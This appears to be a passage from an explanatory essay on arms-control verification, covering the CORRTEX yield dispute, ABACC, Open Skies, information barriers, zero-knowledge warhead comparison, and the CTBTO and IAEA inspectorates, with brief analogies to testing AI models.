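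It also called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. Van der Vink and Paine object that a cable, like a seismometer, measures how rock moves, and the analyst must infer the energy from that. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which stretch of data analysts use. One American explosion in granite had a known yield of 62 kilotons, but estimates from 4.5 milliseconds of cable data ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110. Using a shorter stretch lowered the average to 60. Analysts choose the stretch based on experience with similar rock, which they might not have at a foreign site.

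Seismologists could also reduce their uncertainty by combining different kinds of wave. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to a factor K, the combination is accurate to a factor

F = K^(1/√Z),

so three methods that are each good to a factor of 2 give about 1.5 together. This again reduces only the random error. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismology could measure large tests at Semipalatinsk to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 as things stood, and 1.3 once someone had calibrated the site. CORRTEX could do the calibrating, after which the foreign crews could go home and the seismometers could take over. The two methods were rivals mainly because of the politics around them.

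At their Moscow summit in 1988, the two governments agreed that each would measure one explosion at the other's test site. Both could use hydrodynamic instruments, the family of close-range shock-wave methods to which CORRTEX belongs. (Foreign equipment a few metres from a bomb might also pick up design secrets, a problem for the next section.)

The first explosion was an American one in Nevada in August, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Americans put CORRTEX cables both in the bomb's own hole and in a second hole. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Washington Post report that the readings were around 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned, and pointed out that CORRTEX, the method the United States favoured, had registered an American violation. The State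 Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the chief US negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. The readings were consistent with compliance, since an instrument accurate to a factor of 1.3 can easily read 163 kilotons for a 140-kiloton explosion. American officials had been slower to allow for such errors when judging Soviet tests.

The second explosion was a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In a statement that day, President Reagan said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). He almost certainly made the statement before that day's data had been fully analysed.

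American and Soviet seismologists also recorded the explosion together, at four stations within 750 kilometres of it. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, put the yield at 118 kilotons. They used waves that travel through the Earth's crust and so avoid the hot mantle under Nevada. But they converted magnitude to yield with a Nevada formula, and the Office of Technology Assessment had warned that such formulas would need some adjustment for Kazakhstan.

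#### Data that stayed inside two governments

The US government refused to publish the Soviet yield from the experiment or the yields Moscow had handed over for five earlier tests. According to Cochran's sworn account, a Soviet deputy foreign minister said his side had suggested publication and the Americans had refused. The former US ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed to release the data. Campaigners, including the NRDC, sued for the figures, and the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

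Outside scientists had less evidence. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and a seismometer array in Norway had measured the crustal waves from four of them. The measurements fitted the published yields to within 30%. Ringdal (1989), in *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions*, also reports that these waves give very stable magnitudes. This is decent evidence that the published yields were accurate, though the fit would have been just as good if they had all been understated by the same proportion. The joint experiment could rule that out, but only for people with access to its results.

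#### What changed by 1990

In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations from its annual report on Soviet compliance and said only that past evidence suggested a number of tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification rules, that September, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Arms Control Association lists its means of verification as hydrodynamic measurement, seismic monitoring and on-site inspection. The treaty therefore included both the cable-based hydrodynamic method the Reagan administration had wanted and the seismology it had dismissed as inadequate.

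The joint experiment probably helped, since it showed that foreign crews could measure a bomb at a secret site and leave without a scandal. It also came when the limit no longer mattered much to either country, which made it easier for each to accept the other's measurements. Both could test their large new warheads before the limit took effect in 1976, and more accurate missiles had since reduced the need for big explosions. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test in advance, so it can't catch secret tests under a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that colleagues who opposed such a ban saw this as a virtue.

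### ABACC: a permanent joint inspectorate

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants for more than three decades. They do this through a joint body based in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country supplies inspectors to check the other's plants. The inspectors compare each plant's records with the nuclear material there to make sure that nobody has diverted any to weapons. ABACC says that its inspectors carry out missions almost daily and reach independent technical conclusions.

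This arrangement gives each government direct access to the other's plants. An Argentine official can rely on a measurement that an Argentine inspector took inside a Brazilian enrichment plant. Neither country has to trust a neutral body, and each has a reason to keep its inspections reasonable because the other will be inspecting its plants too.

Other countries have a different worry, that Argentina and Brazil might agree to overlook each other's violations. The Quadripartite Agreement of December 1991 addresses this by adding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants worldwide. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA all signed it. A speaker at the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* on ABACC said that the IAEA is supposed to take the regional inspections into account in its own work, and that the many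 points of contact make this very complicated. Both countries have also kept their national inspection authorities, Marzo (2021) notes, so three bodies may inspect the same material.

In the earlier worked example, the chance of a violation was still 8.7% after a "clean" report from a tester that might give that result whatever it found. If ABACC were that tester and the IAEA also reported "clean" after running its own equally accurate test, the chance would fall to about 1%. It would fall less if the IAEA reused ABACC's samples or instruments.

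Argentina and Brazil had been cooperating on nuclear technology for about a decade before their joint inspections began, so trust between them may have led to the inspections rather than resulted from them. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes a nuclear cooperation agreement that the two countries' military presidents reached in 1980, which led to informal meetings between technical experts. Argentina returned to democracy in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their new presidents got on well, and in 1985 they issued a joint declaration committing both countries to purely peaceful nuclear technology. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, reciprocal inspections began with another declaration in November 1990, and ABACC followed in July 1991.

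ABACC seems to have made cooperation between Argentina and Brazil more durable and easier for outsiders to rely on. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the IAEA treated the existing four-party agreement as meeting their inspection duties under the treaty. But the two countries had mostly reconciled politically before ABACC was created, so their case is weak evidence that joint inspections can reconcile rivals who are still hostile.

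### Open Skies: shared pictures

The Treaty on Open Skies let rival countries collect photographs together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the United States, Canada and 22 European nations signed it in March 1992. It came into force in 2002 and had 34 members before the United States left. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory to observe military forces.

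The rules gave both sides control over the measurement. The visiting country gave at least 72 hours' notice and a flight plan, and the host could propose changes only for safety. Crews from both countries flew together. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) says that sensors could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres, slightly coarser than the best commercial satellite pictures. The members certified the sensors in advance, so the host knew how much detail they could record and the visitor knew that both sides had examined the equipment. Both countries received the data, and any other member could buy a copy.

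The Open Skies pictures added fairly little for the United States, which had excellent satellites. But SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that most other members had little or no access to satellites, and that satellites are limited by cloud and fixed orbits. Open Skies gave these countries pictures whose origin they could vouch for, so they didn't have to rely on what a great power chose to show them. In 2014 Ukraine invited flights that helped to monitor activity along its border with Russia.

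In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian noncompliance, which Russia denied (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, 2020). The withdrawal took effect that November. Russia then wanted the remaining members to promise not to give Washington data about Russian territory (Congressional Research Service, *The Open Skies Treaty*, 2020). The possibility of such sharing was a serious problem for Moscow because many of those members were American allies. In January 2021 Russia announced that it would leave as well, and its foreign ministry called the American reason a "fictitious pretext" (The Moscow Times, 2021). The Russian parliament's withdrawal bill cited the Americans' continued ability to receive information (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Treaty on Open Skies*). President Putin approved the withdrawal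 in June, after the Biden administration had said it would not rejoin (Rammer, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*, 2021).

In these accounts, the two governments argued about whether Russia was following the rules, and then about who would receive the pictures, but neither complained that the other had faked photographs. Certified cameras and mixed crews could make the pictures trustworthy, but they could not stop a member from leaving, and the Americans, who needed the flights least, left first.

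### Did joint operation produce acceptance, or did better relations?

In all three cases, relations improved before the rivals agreed to measure together. Van der Vink and Paine themselves link the change in nuclear monitoring to the easing of the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's open skies proposal in the 1950s because it regarded overflights as espionage, and the idea succeeded only after President Bush revived it in 1989. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) describes the Open Skies Treaty as one of several agreements the two sides negotiated in the unique moment when the Cold War ended. On this view, governments measure together once they are on friendlier terms, and joint measurement explains little by itself.

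Better relations do not fully explain the test-ban dispute. In late June 1988, weeks after the Moscow summit, the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that Soviet violations were "likely". Asked why, he said that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Being unable to check a rival is not evidence that the rival is cheating, but shared measurements can address that doubt in a way that a friendly summit cannot. By February 1990 the US government had received the Soviet yields, measured a Soviet explosion for itself and softened the charge. A new president had also taken office and the Cold War was ending, so the timing cannot show how much the measurements contributed.

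The 1986 stations are a useful comparison because they produced joint measurements without a willing American government. The scientists worked well together and the data were good, yet the White House kept complaining that it had no data. Cooperation between scientists evidently didn't lead to acceptance of the results when the government that had to use them preferred another method and opposed the treaty that the results might support.

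With Open Skies, by contrast, relations got much worse while the joint system was running. The flights continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the United States stayed in the treaty for six more years. So joint measurement can outlast some of the goodwill that made it possible, at least where each side still benefits from it.

Most plausibly, better relations got the instruments into the country, and the instruments then settled questions that goodwill could not, such as the right value of a. But the evidence has a large gap, because no joint measurement in these cases found a serious violation that the accused government then acted on. The closest was the reading of 155 to 163 kilotons in Nevada, which both governments readily attributed to measurement error.

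## Secrecy: testing an object without revealing it

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union lowered cables beside each other's bombs to measure their yield, but the cables might also have picked up design secrets. Inspecting a rival's weapons often carries this risk, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason rivals sign so few agreements to limit weapons.

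### The transparency–security trade-off

Their argument goes like this:

1. Building weapons is expensive for both sides, so both would gain from an agreement to build fewer.
2. Each side is tempted to cheat in secret. An agreement will last only if the other side has a good enough chance of catching it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.
3. Satellites and spies provide that chance for some weapons. For others, a state has to let inspectors in.
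4. Inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. They may also see where its defences are weak. If they learn too much, their government will do better by using the information in a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. An agreement has to avoid this, which is the security requirement.
5. If catching cheats takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, no agreement is possible.

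Coe and Vaynman also write the transparency requirement as a formula. In simpler symbols, and without its discount for the future, it is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the inspecting side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons, and k is what the attempt costs. S is what the two states together save by having an agreement, which is also the most the inspecting side can offer as a reward for keeping it. The cheater loses that reward if the inspecting side detects the attempt or the new weapons appear.

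Suppose λ is 10%, G is 100, k is 2 and S is 10. The expected gain from cheating is 8, so the chance of losing the reward must be at least 80%, which requires inspectors to detect about 78% of unfinished attempts. An agreement is possible if the inspected state can safely allow enough access for inspectors to detect 85%, but not if it can safely allow only enough for 70%.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always find an agreement if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. This seems too strong, since better monitoring would hardly have won over the Pentagon officials who were glad that CORRTEX could not verify a complete test ban. Coe and Vaynman reply that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, and that domestic opponents have so much influence because secrecy keeps inspections weak.

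Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, and the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but in Coe and Vaynman's account it was protecting Saddam's security. They take much of this account from one researcher, Gregory Koblentz. The more common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

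States may also refuse inspections to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have found how low its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany.

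The main objection to the argument is that technology can loosen the trade-off. In the early 1980s, for example, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. American officials later devised a sensor for the exit of a missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The sensor was only part of the reason the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987. Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their forces.

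Coe and Vaynman accept that better sensors can help, and so can a third-party inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. So the trade-off depends on the available instruments and can ease as they improve. But a better instrument protects only secrets inside the object it measures. It would not have helped in Saddam's palaces, where the secrets were the layout and the guards, which inspectors would have seen as they walked through.

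In her new book, Vaynman looks beyond secrecy and argues that uncertainty from domestic changes, such as a new leader, can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### One instrument, two demands

Suppose Arden, one of the invented states from the first section, has promised to dismantle some nuclear warheads. Its rival, Brume, wants to confirm that a sealed container holds one. Brume has to be sure that the detector works as designed and that its readings are genuine (authentication). Arden has to be sure that the detector will not reveal secrets (certification). *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, lists both among the requirements for any inspection system.

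If Arden supplies the detector, it could add a hidden switch that turns on the green light whatever is in the container, so Brume cannot authenticate the detector. If Brume supplies the detector, hidden memory could store the full reading for Brume's weapons designers, so Arden cannot certify it.

Examining the detector beforehand is of limited help, because it will probably stay in Arden between inspections, where Arden could tamper with it. Arden is also unlikely to let Brume take it home for another look once it has measured a real warhead. The electronics are hard to inspect in any case. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that such a detector is likely to contain chips with millions of components around 50 nanometres in size, much too small for X-ray imaging to show.

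Testing a secret AI model creates the same two demands. The company may fear that the tester's software will copy the model, and the tester may fear that the company will present a tamer model than the one it sells. (One proposed answer, the trusted execution environment, comes up in the section on proposals for shared AI evaluation.)

### Making the instrument acceptable to both sides

Arden and Brume could start by designing the detector together, so that both know what every part is for. But a shared design does not show that the unit in the inspection room matches the drawings.

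Random selection addresses this. Arden builds ten identical detectors, and Brume picks nine at random to take home and dismantle, then uses the tenth for the inspection. If Arden has rigged one detector, the chance that Brume uses it is only one in ten. If Arden has rigged two or more, Brume's engineers are certain to receive at least one. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* reverses the method, so that the inspector makes the detectors and the host destroys a random sample to check them. Either way, the engineers must be able to recognise a rigged detector, which is difficult if the change is inside a chip.

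Detectors that pass must then stay unaltered. The two sides can store them in a container with both sides' seals, so that neither can open it alone without leaving a trace. The unclonable sensor has something like its own seal. Before handing it over, the inspector shines a laser into it at randomly chosen points and angles and records the resulting patterns, which would be different for a substitute.

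Even a genuine detector that no one has tampered with takes a reading that Brume must not see. An information barrier hides that reading by separating the measurement from the display. The detector records the radiation from the container, a processor compares the reading with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The secret data still exist briefly inside the barrier, so each side has to trust it, which, as Kowitt and colleagues observe, shifts the problem from the warhead to the barrier.

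#### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system that would let the IAEA check nuclear material from weapons programmes. Weapons secrets still had to be kept from the IAEA, because its inspectors come from many countries and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help others acquire the bomb.

The three parties developed an information barrier to check agreed attributes of a container's contents. According to Glaser and colleagues, it confirmed only that plutonium was present, that there was at least a minimum mass of it, and that its mix of isotopes was within set limits. One advantage is that nobody has to compare the container with a real warhead. But other plutonium with the right mix of isotopes would also pass, and the host knows exactly how little is enough. If the minimum were two kilograms and a warhead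 component contained four, the host could keep half the plutonium and still pass.

The initiative had no target for how much material the IAEA would check. It left behind a Model Verification Agreement. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood examine whether it could be a basis for future agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-armed states.

#### The UK–Norway Initiative

Hoibraten (2011) describes the project between Britain and Norway as the first collaboration between a nuclear-armed country and one without nuclear weapons on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. According to Mykkeltveit (2012), the two countries began developing an information barrier together in 2007 and wanted it to be robust, simple and fairly cheap.

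The barrier had to recognise a radioactive source inside a sealed container. The two teams used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that cannot fuel a bomb. According to the UK government, this let both sides discuss every technical problem freely. They also rehearsed inspections with a mock weapon. Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland and Britain played the inspectors, and in 2010 they swapped roles. Work on the barrier continued until at least 2015. The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative (2015) reports that students from six countries, including Russia and the United States, had taken part in related exercises.

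The project showed that a nuclear-armed country can build a barrier together with one that must not learn its secrets, but not that the barrier would work on a real warhead. The teams also could not discuss real weapons material as freely as they had discussed cobalt. Britain and Norway are NATO allies, so neither had much reason to suspect the other of sabotage. And detecting the right material does not prove that the object is a weapon. Persbo and Bjorningstad think inspectors may be unable to prove this without opening the warhead, which would reveal its design, so any agreement has to tolerate some uncertainty.

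#### A barrier without chips

Kowitt and colleagues tried to solve the problem of hidden circuits by building a barrier with no digital electronics. It contains about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. A pulsed source fires neutrons at the object, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so the arrival time gives a neutron's energy. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in time windows the parties agreed on in advance, and it displays the total on a row of lights. The full signal passes through only 15 of the parts.

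In a test, the circuit distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which represented a genuine component, from plates of depleted uranium, which represented a fake. The circuit is an improvement on inspecting millions of transistors. But the researchers acknowledge that somebody could still swap a part at the factory or during shipping, and they have not yet worked out how to check the detector, its power supply or the cables.

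### Comparing warheads without measuring the secret

Inspectors can also compare each declared warhead with one they already accept as genuine, instead of checking for agreed attributes. This makes it much harder to hold back plutonium, but a full comparison would normally require the most sensitive data. Glaser and colleagues suggested in 2012 that inspectors could avoid needing this data by using a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography that convinces someone a statement is true without telling them anything else.

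An example with marbles shows how to test an object without revealing it. Alice has two bags with equal numbers of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. Once he is satisfied that the buckets in each pair match, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held equal numbers, but Bob cannot work out how many marbles came from each bag.

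#### A numerical example

The version that Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in *Nature* in 2014 uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors behind it. The pattern of neutrons that pass through would reveal the design, so the host first gives each detector a "preload", a count that is the reverse of the one the host expects.

Suppose 620 neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at a certain point. Arden preloads the detector there with 380, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000, the same total the detector would reach with no preload and nothing in front of it. If all the detectors read 1,000, Brume learns that the item matches but nothing about its shape or materials. A fake that lets 700 neutrons through at that point would produce a total of 1,080.

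Arden could try to hide the fake by preloading 300 instead of 380. To prevent this, Brume tests the genuine warhead and the declared one side by side, and decides which detector goes with which only after Arden has preloaded both. These are the possible readings:

| Preload | Genuine warhead (620 pass) | Fake (700 pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 380, made for the genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| 300, made for the fake | 920 | 1,000 |

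If Arden prepares one detector of each kind, it has a 50% chance that Brume will pair them the way it hoped. Otherwise the readings are 920 and 1,080, and Brume knows something is wrong. Five rounds with fresh detectors and fresh choices leave Arden about a 3% chance of escaping. Preparing two identical detectors does not help, because the genuine warhead and the fake would then give different readings. The method works because Arden has to commit itself before it knows Brume's choice. (AI testers keep questions secret for a related reason, as the section on validity describes.)

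Real neutron counts vary randomly. For an average of 1,000, the standard deviation is √1,000, or about 32, so a count of 1,080 is only 2.5 standard deviations above average. A genuine warhead would produce a count at least that far from 1,000 about once in 90 measurements. With ten times as many neutrons, the fake would produce a count of about 10,800 instead of 10,000, a difference of eight standard deviations.

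The random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. If Arden set the preload at exactly 380 every time, only the other 620 counts would vary, and the standard deviation would be about 25 instead of 32. After enough tests, Brume could estimate the standard deviation and calculate the 620 from it. The preload therefore has to vary randomly in the same way as a neutron count, so that the total varies as it would with nothing in front of the detector.

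#### The experimental test

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method on five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Their detectors were seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron turns a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in the gel, so the host can preload a tube by exposing it to neutrons. The tubes contain no electronics for anyone to tamper with.

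The researchers set the expected total at 1,191 bubbles per tube over ten exposures. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result, with only the expected random variation. They then tried four fakes. The test easily caught the ones with the cubes swapped from left to right, with a steel cube added and with a steel cube removed. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine item would produce a result like that about 1.3% of the time, and the researchers recommended a stricter threshold or repeated tests for differences that small.

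Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection, with nine declared warheads and one genuine reference. The host's best way to cheat is to make all nine declared warheads fake and prepare nine preloads to match. It then needs the one preload that matches a genuine warhead to be used on the reference, a one in ten chance. If the test also misses 10% of mismatches, the host escapes detection 19% of the time in a single round. The researchers think this risk of being caught might be enough to deter cheating, and more rounds would lower the host's chance of escaping.

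The experiment is good evidence that the principle works, but it involved no uranium or plutonium and used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy.

#### What a failed test gives away

The test protects secrets only when the readings come out flat. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes several ways an honest host could reveal its secrets by accident. In the numerical example, if the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector would still read 380, and Brume could subtract that from 1,000 to get the secret 620. If the warhead stood slightly out of line, the edges of its parts would show up in the readings. A misalignment too small to notice in one test could become visible over many tests.

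The reviewers also note a difference from cryptography, where Bob cannot convince a third person, who might suspect that he and Alice invented the exchange. In arms control, both sides usually want to convince other countries too. Outsiders who worried that Argentina and Brazil might overlook each other's violations would have the same worry about these tests, unless somebody they trusted chose the detectors.

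Another way to hide the reading is to put a filter of secret thickness in the beam. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment that compared objects this way. The inspector can work out at most the combined mass of the filter and the object, so if the total is six kilograms, the object could weigh anything up to six. According to Kowitt and colleagues, scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have recently built on this line of research. Scientists in rival countries can evidently develop such methods from each other's published work, though their governments have not yet relied on one.

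### Where the first genuine warhead comes from

All these comparisons depend on the reference being genuine. If Arden supplied ten identical empty containers and called one of them the genuine warhead, all ten would pass. Marleau and colleagues say they saw no way to prevent this within the method.

The usual proposal is to take the reference from a weapon in active service. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, pick a deployed missile at random and remove a warhead. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena (2017)* reasons that this warhead should be real, because a country's nuclear deterrent depends on real warheads on its missiles. If Arden had put dummies on a tenth of its missiles, it would have weakened its forces for a 10% chance of inspectors picking one.

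This is a sensible way to establish the reference, because the guarantee comes from Arden's own interests. It is less convincing for warhead types that Arden keeps only in storage, since Arden loses much less by having a dummy in a warehouse. The inspectors must also ensure that nobody swaps the reference afterwards. In the zero-knowledge method, the reference warhead itself must be present at every comparison, so it may need guarding for as long as inspections continue.

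The surprise visit also needs a treaty that allows it. New START, which limited the deployed long-range warheads of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and even its limits did not cover warheads in storage.

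## Data and verdict: international inspectorates

Even after inspectors confirm that a container holds a warhead, somebody has to decide whether its owner has broken a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) leaves that kind of decision to governments. The IAEA decides for itself whether a country seems to be keeping its nuclear material out of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) used to say only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, and which one. Since 2018 it has also had the job of naming who used chemical weapons in Syria.

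| Body | Who measures | What members receive | Who draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | A worldwide network of stations | Raw data and daily bulletins | Each member government |
| IAEA | Its own inspectors, who also check governments' declarations | Findings, while the declarations stay confidential | The IAEA, whose board can refer a country to the UN Security Council |
| OPCW | Its own inspectors and approved national laboratories | A report, without the laboratories' full results | The OPCW on the chemical and, for Syria, on the perpetrator |

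### The test-ban network

The 1996 treaty behind the CTBTO bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The organisation's network has more than 300 facilities, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Some stations record waves in the ground, and others record sound in the ocean or very low-frequency sound in the air. Another group filters the air for radioactive particles and gases, which are the best evidence that an explosion was nuclear.

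A measurement reaches a government in several steps:

1. The station adds a digital signature to its data, a code that anyone can check and that no longer matches if somebody alters the data. A country with a station on its soil therefore cannot quietly edit the readings.
2. The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, some in real time and some on request.
3. Computers there match signals from different stations and produce an automatic list of events.
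4. Analysts correct the list and publish a reviewed bulletin, which they have done daily since February 2000, according to Wang, Rambolamanana and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*.
5. Every member can download both the raw data and the bulletin, and makes "the final judgement" on a suspicious event itself.

The signature protects the data only after the sensor has recorded them, so it would not reveal tampering with the sensor itself. But a cheat would have to tamper with sensors at many stations in many countries.

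The CTBTO's network has detected all six declared nuclear tests of this century, all of them North Korean, according to a CTBTO statement carried by KNDC, Kazakhstan's national data centre. After the 2009 test, members had a location, depth and magnitude at 02:24 GMT, about an hour and a half after the explosion (CTBTO's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*). Analysts soon narrowed the site to 860 square kilometres, within the 1,000 that the treaty allows an on-site inspection to cover (CTBTO's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test*). But no inspectors could go, because the treaty is not in force. It still needs ratification by countries including the United States and China.

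No station found radioactive gas from North Korea's 2009 test, so the evidence that the explosion was nuclear came partly from the country's own announcement. After the 2013 test, stations detected radioactive xenon, but only about 55 days later.

Members also have to work out the size of an explosion. Early data from 37 stations put North Korea's 2017 test at magnitude 5.8 (CTBTO 2017). The Nevada formula from the 150-kiloton dispute would convert that to about 200 kilotons, or about 70 if North Korean rock needs the 0.35 correction that Sykes and his colleagues used for Kazakhstan. Two governments with identical bulletins could therefore reach yield estimates that differ by a factor of nearly three.

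North Korea's tests put little strain on the arrangement because the country announced every one and nobody had much reason to dispute the verdict.

#### The disputed event of June 2020

A harder case arose in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 event that a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan had recorded from 720 kilometres away. He said the signal did not fit an earthquake or mining and almost certainly came from a single explosion at China's Lop Nor test site.

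Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both of these were far weaker. He concluded that the cause could not be established with confidence from these data alone. RIA Novosti's *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026) gives coordinates about 160 kilometres apart for the two events, though positions for such weak signals are probably rough. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own testing.

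In these accounts, people disagree about how to interpret the station's readings, but nobody claims the readings are false. Yeaw says China hid the test by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the rock. This is physically possible, but it makes the accusation hard to refute, because a hidden test and many harmless events would both produce a weak signal.

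President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A reader who suspects that Washington wanted a pretext has reason to discount Yeaw's verdict, since Washington might have made the accusation whatever the data showed. But every member government can examine the signal, so none has to rely on his reading of it.

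The United States also set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its own ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the allegation against China. The experiment may well improve American estimates, but Chinese seismologists would have more reason to use the results if they had taken part or could see the data.

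#### Governments that cannot read the data

Because the treaty leaves the verdict to members, they need people who can analyse seismic waves. Twenty-five years after it opened for signature, about a quarter of signatories lacked a secure account for receiving data, a national data centre, or both (CTBTO (2023)). The organisation has been trying to close this gap since 2022, and still describes this work as a key part of its training for its 187 signatories (CTBTO (2026)).

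Belgium is one of the countries that interpret the CTBTO's data themselves. NDC.be's *Summary of activities in 2023* reports that its national centre reviewed 463 measurements of airborne particles that year to decide whether the detections flagged in Vienna mattered. The centre dismissed most of them and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest. A government that accepts the CTBTO's data but has no such centre must also accept another government's interpretation.

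### The IAEA's own conclusions

The IAEA does this analysis for its members. Roughly once a year, its staff compare three kinds of information about each country (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*): the country's declaration of its nuclear material, the inspectors' own measurements, and other sources such as scientific articles, news reports and what governments choose to tell the agency about each other.

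For a plant, the country submits a list giving the type, quantity, form and location of each item of nuclear material. Analysts compare this with earlier lists and with what inspectors found, to see whether any material is missing. In Argentina and Brazil, ABACC's inspectors do similar work alongside the IAEA's. Information from rival governments may be biased, but the IAEA can check it against what the country reports and what inspectors find before using it.

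The IAEA reports its findings to a board of 35 governments, which then makes a second, political decision about whether to refer a country to the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The agency cannot punish anyone itself. After an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, the board referred the case, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

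A government can accept a verdict of compliance and still abandon the agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied with it. The Trump administration objected that the limits on Iran's nuclear programme were too weak, and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's role in regional conflicts. Those objections applied even if Iran was complying. Some critics also doubted that inspectors could find secret nuclear work.

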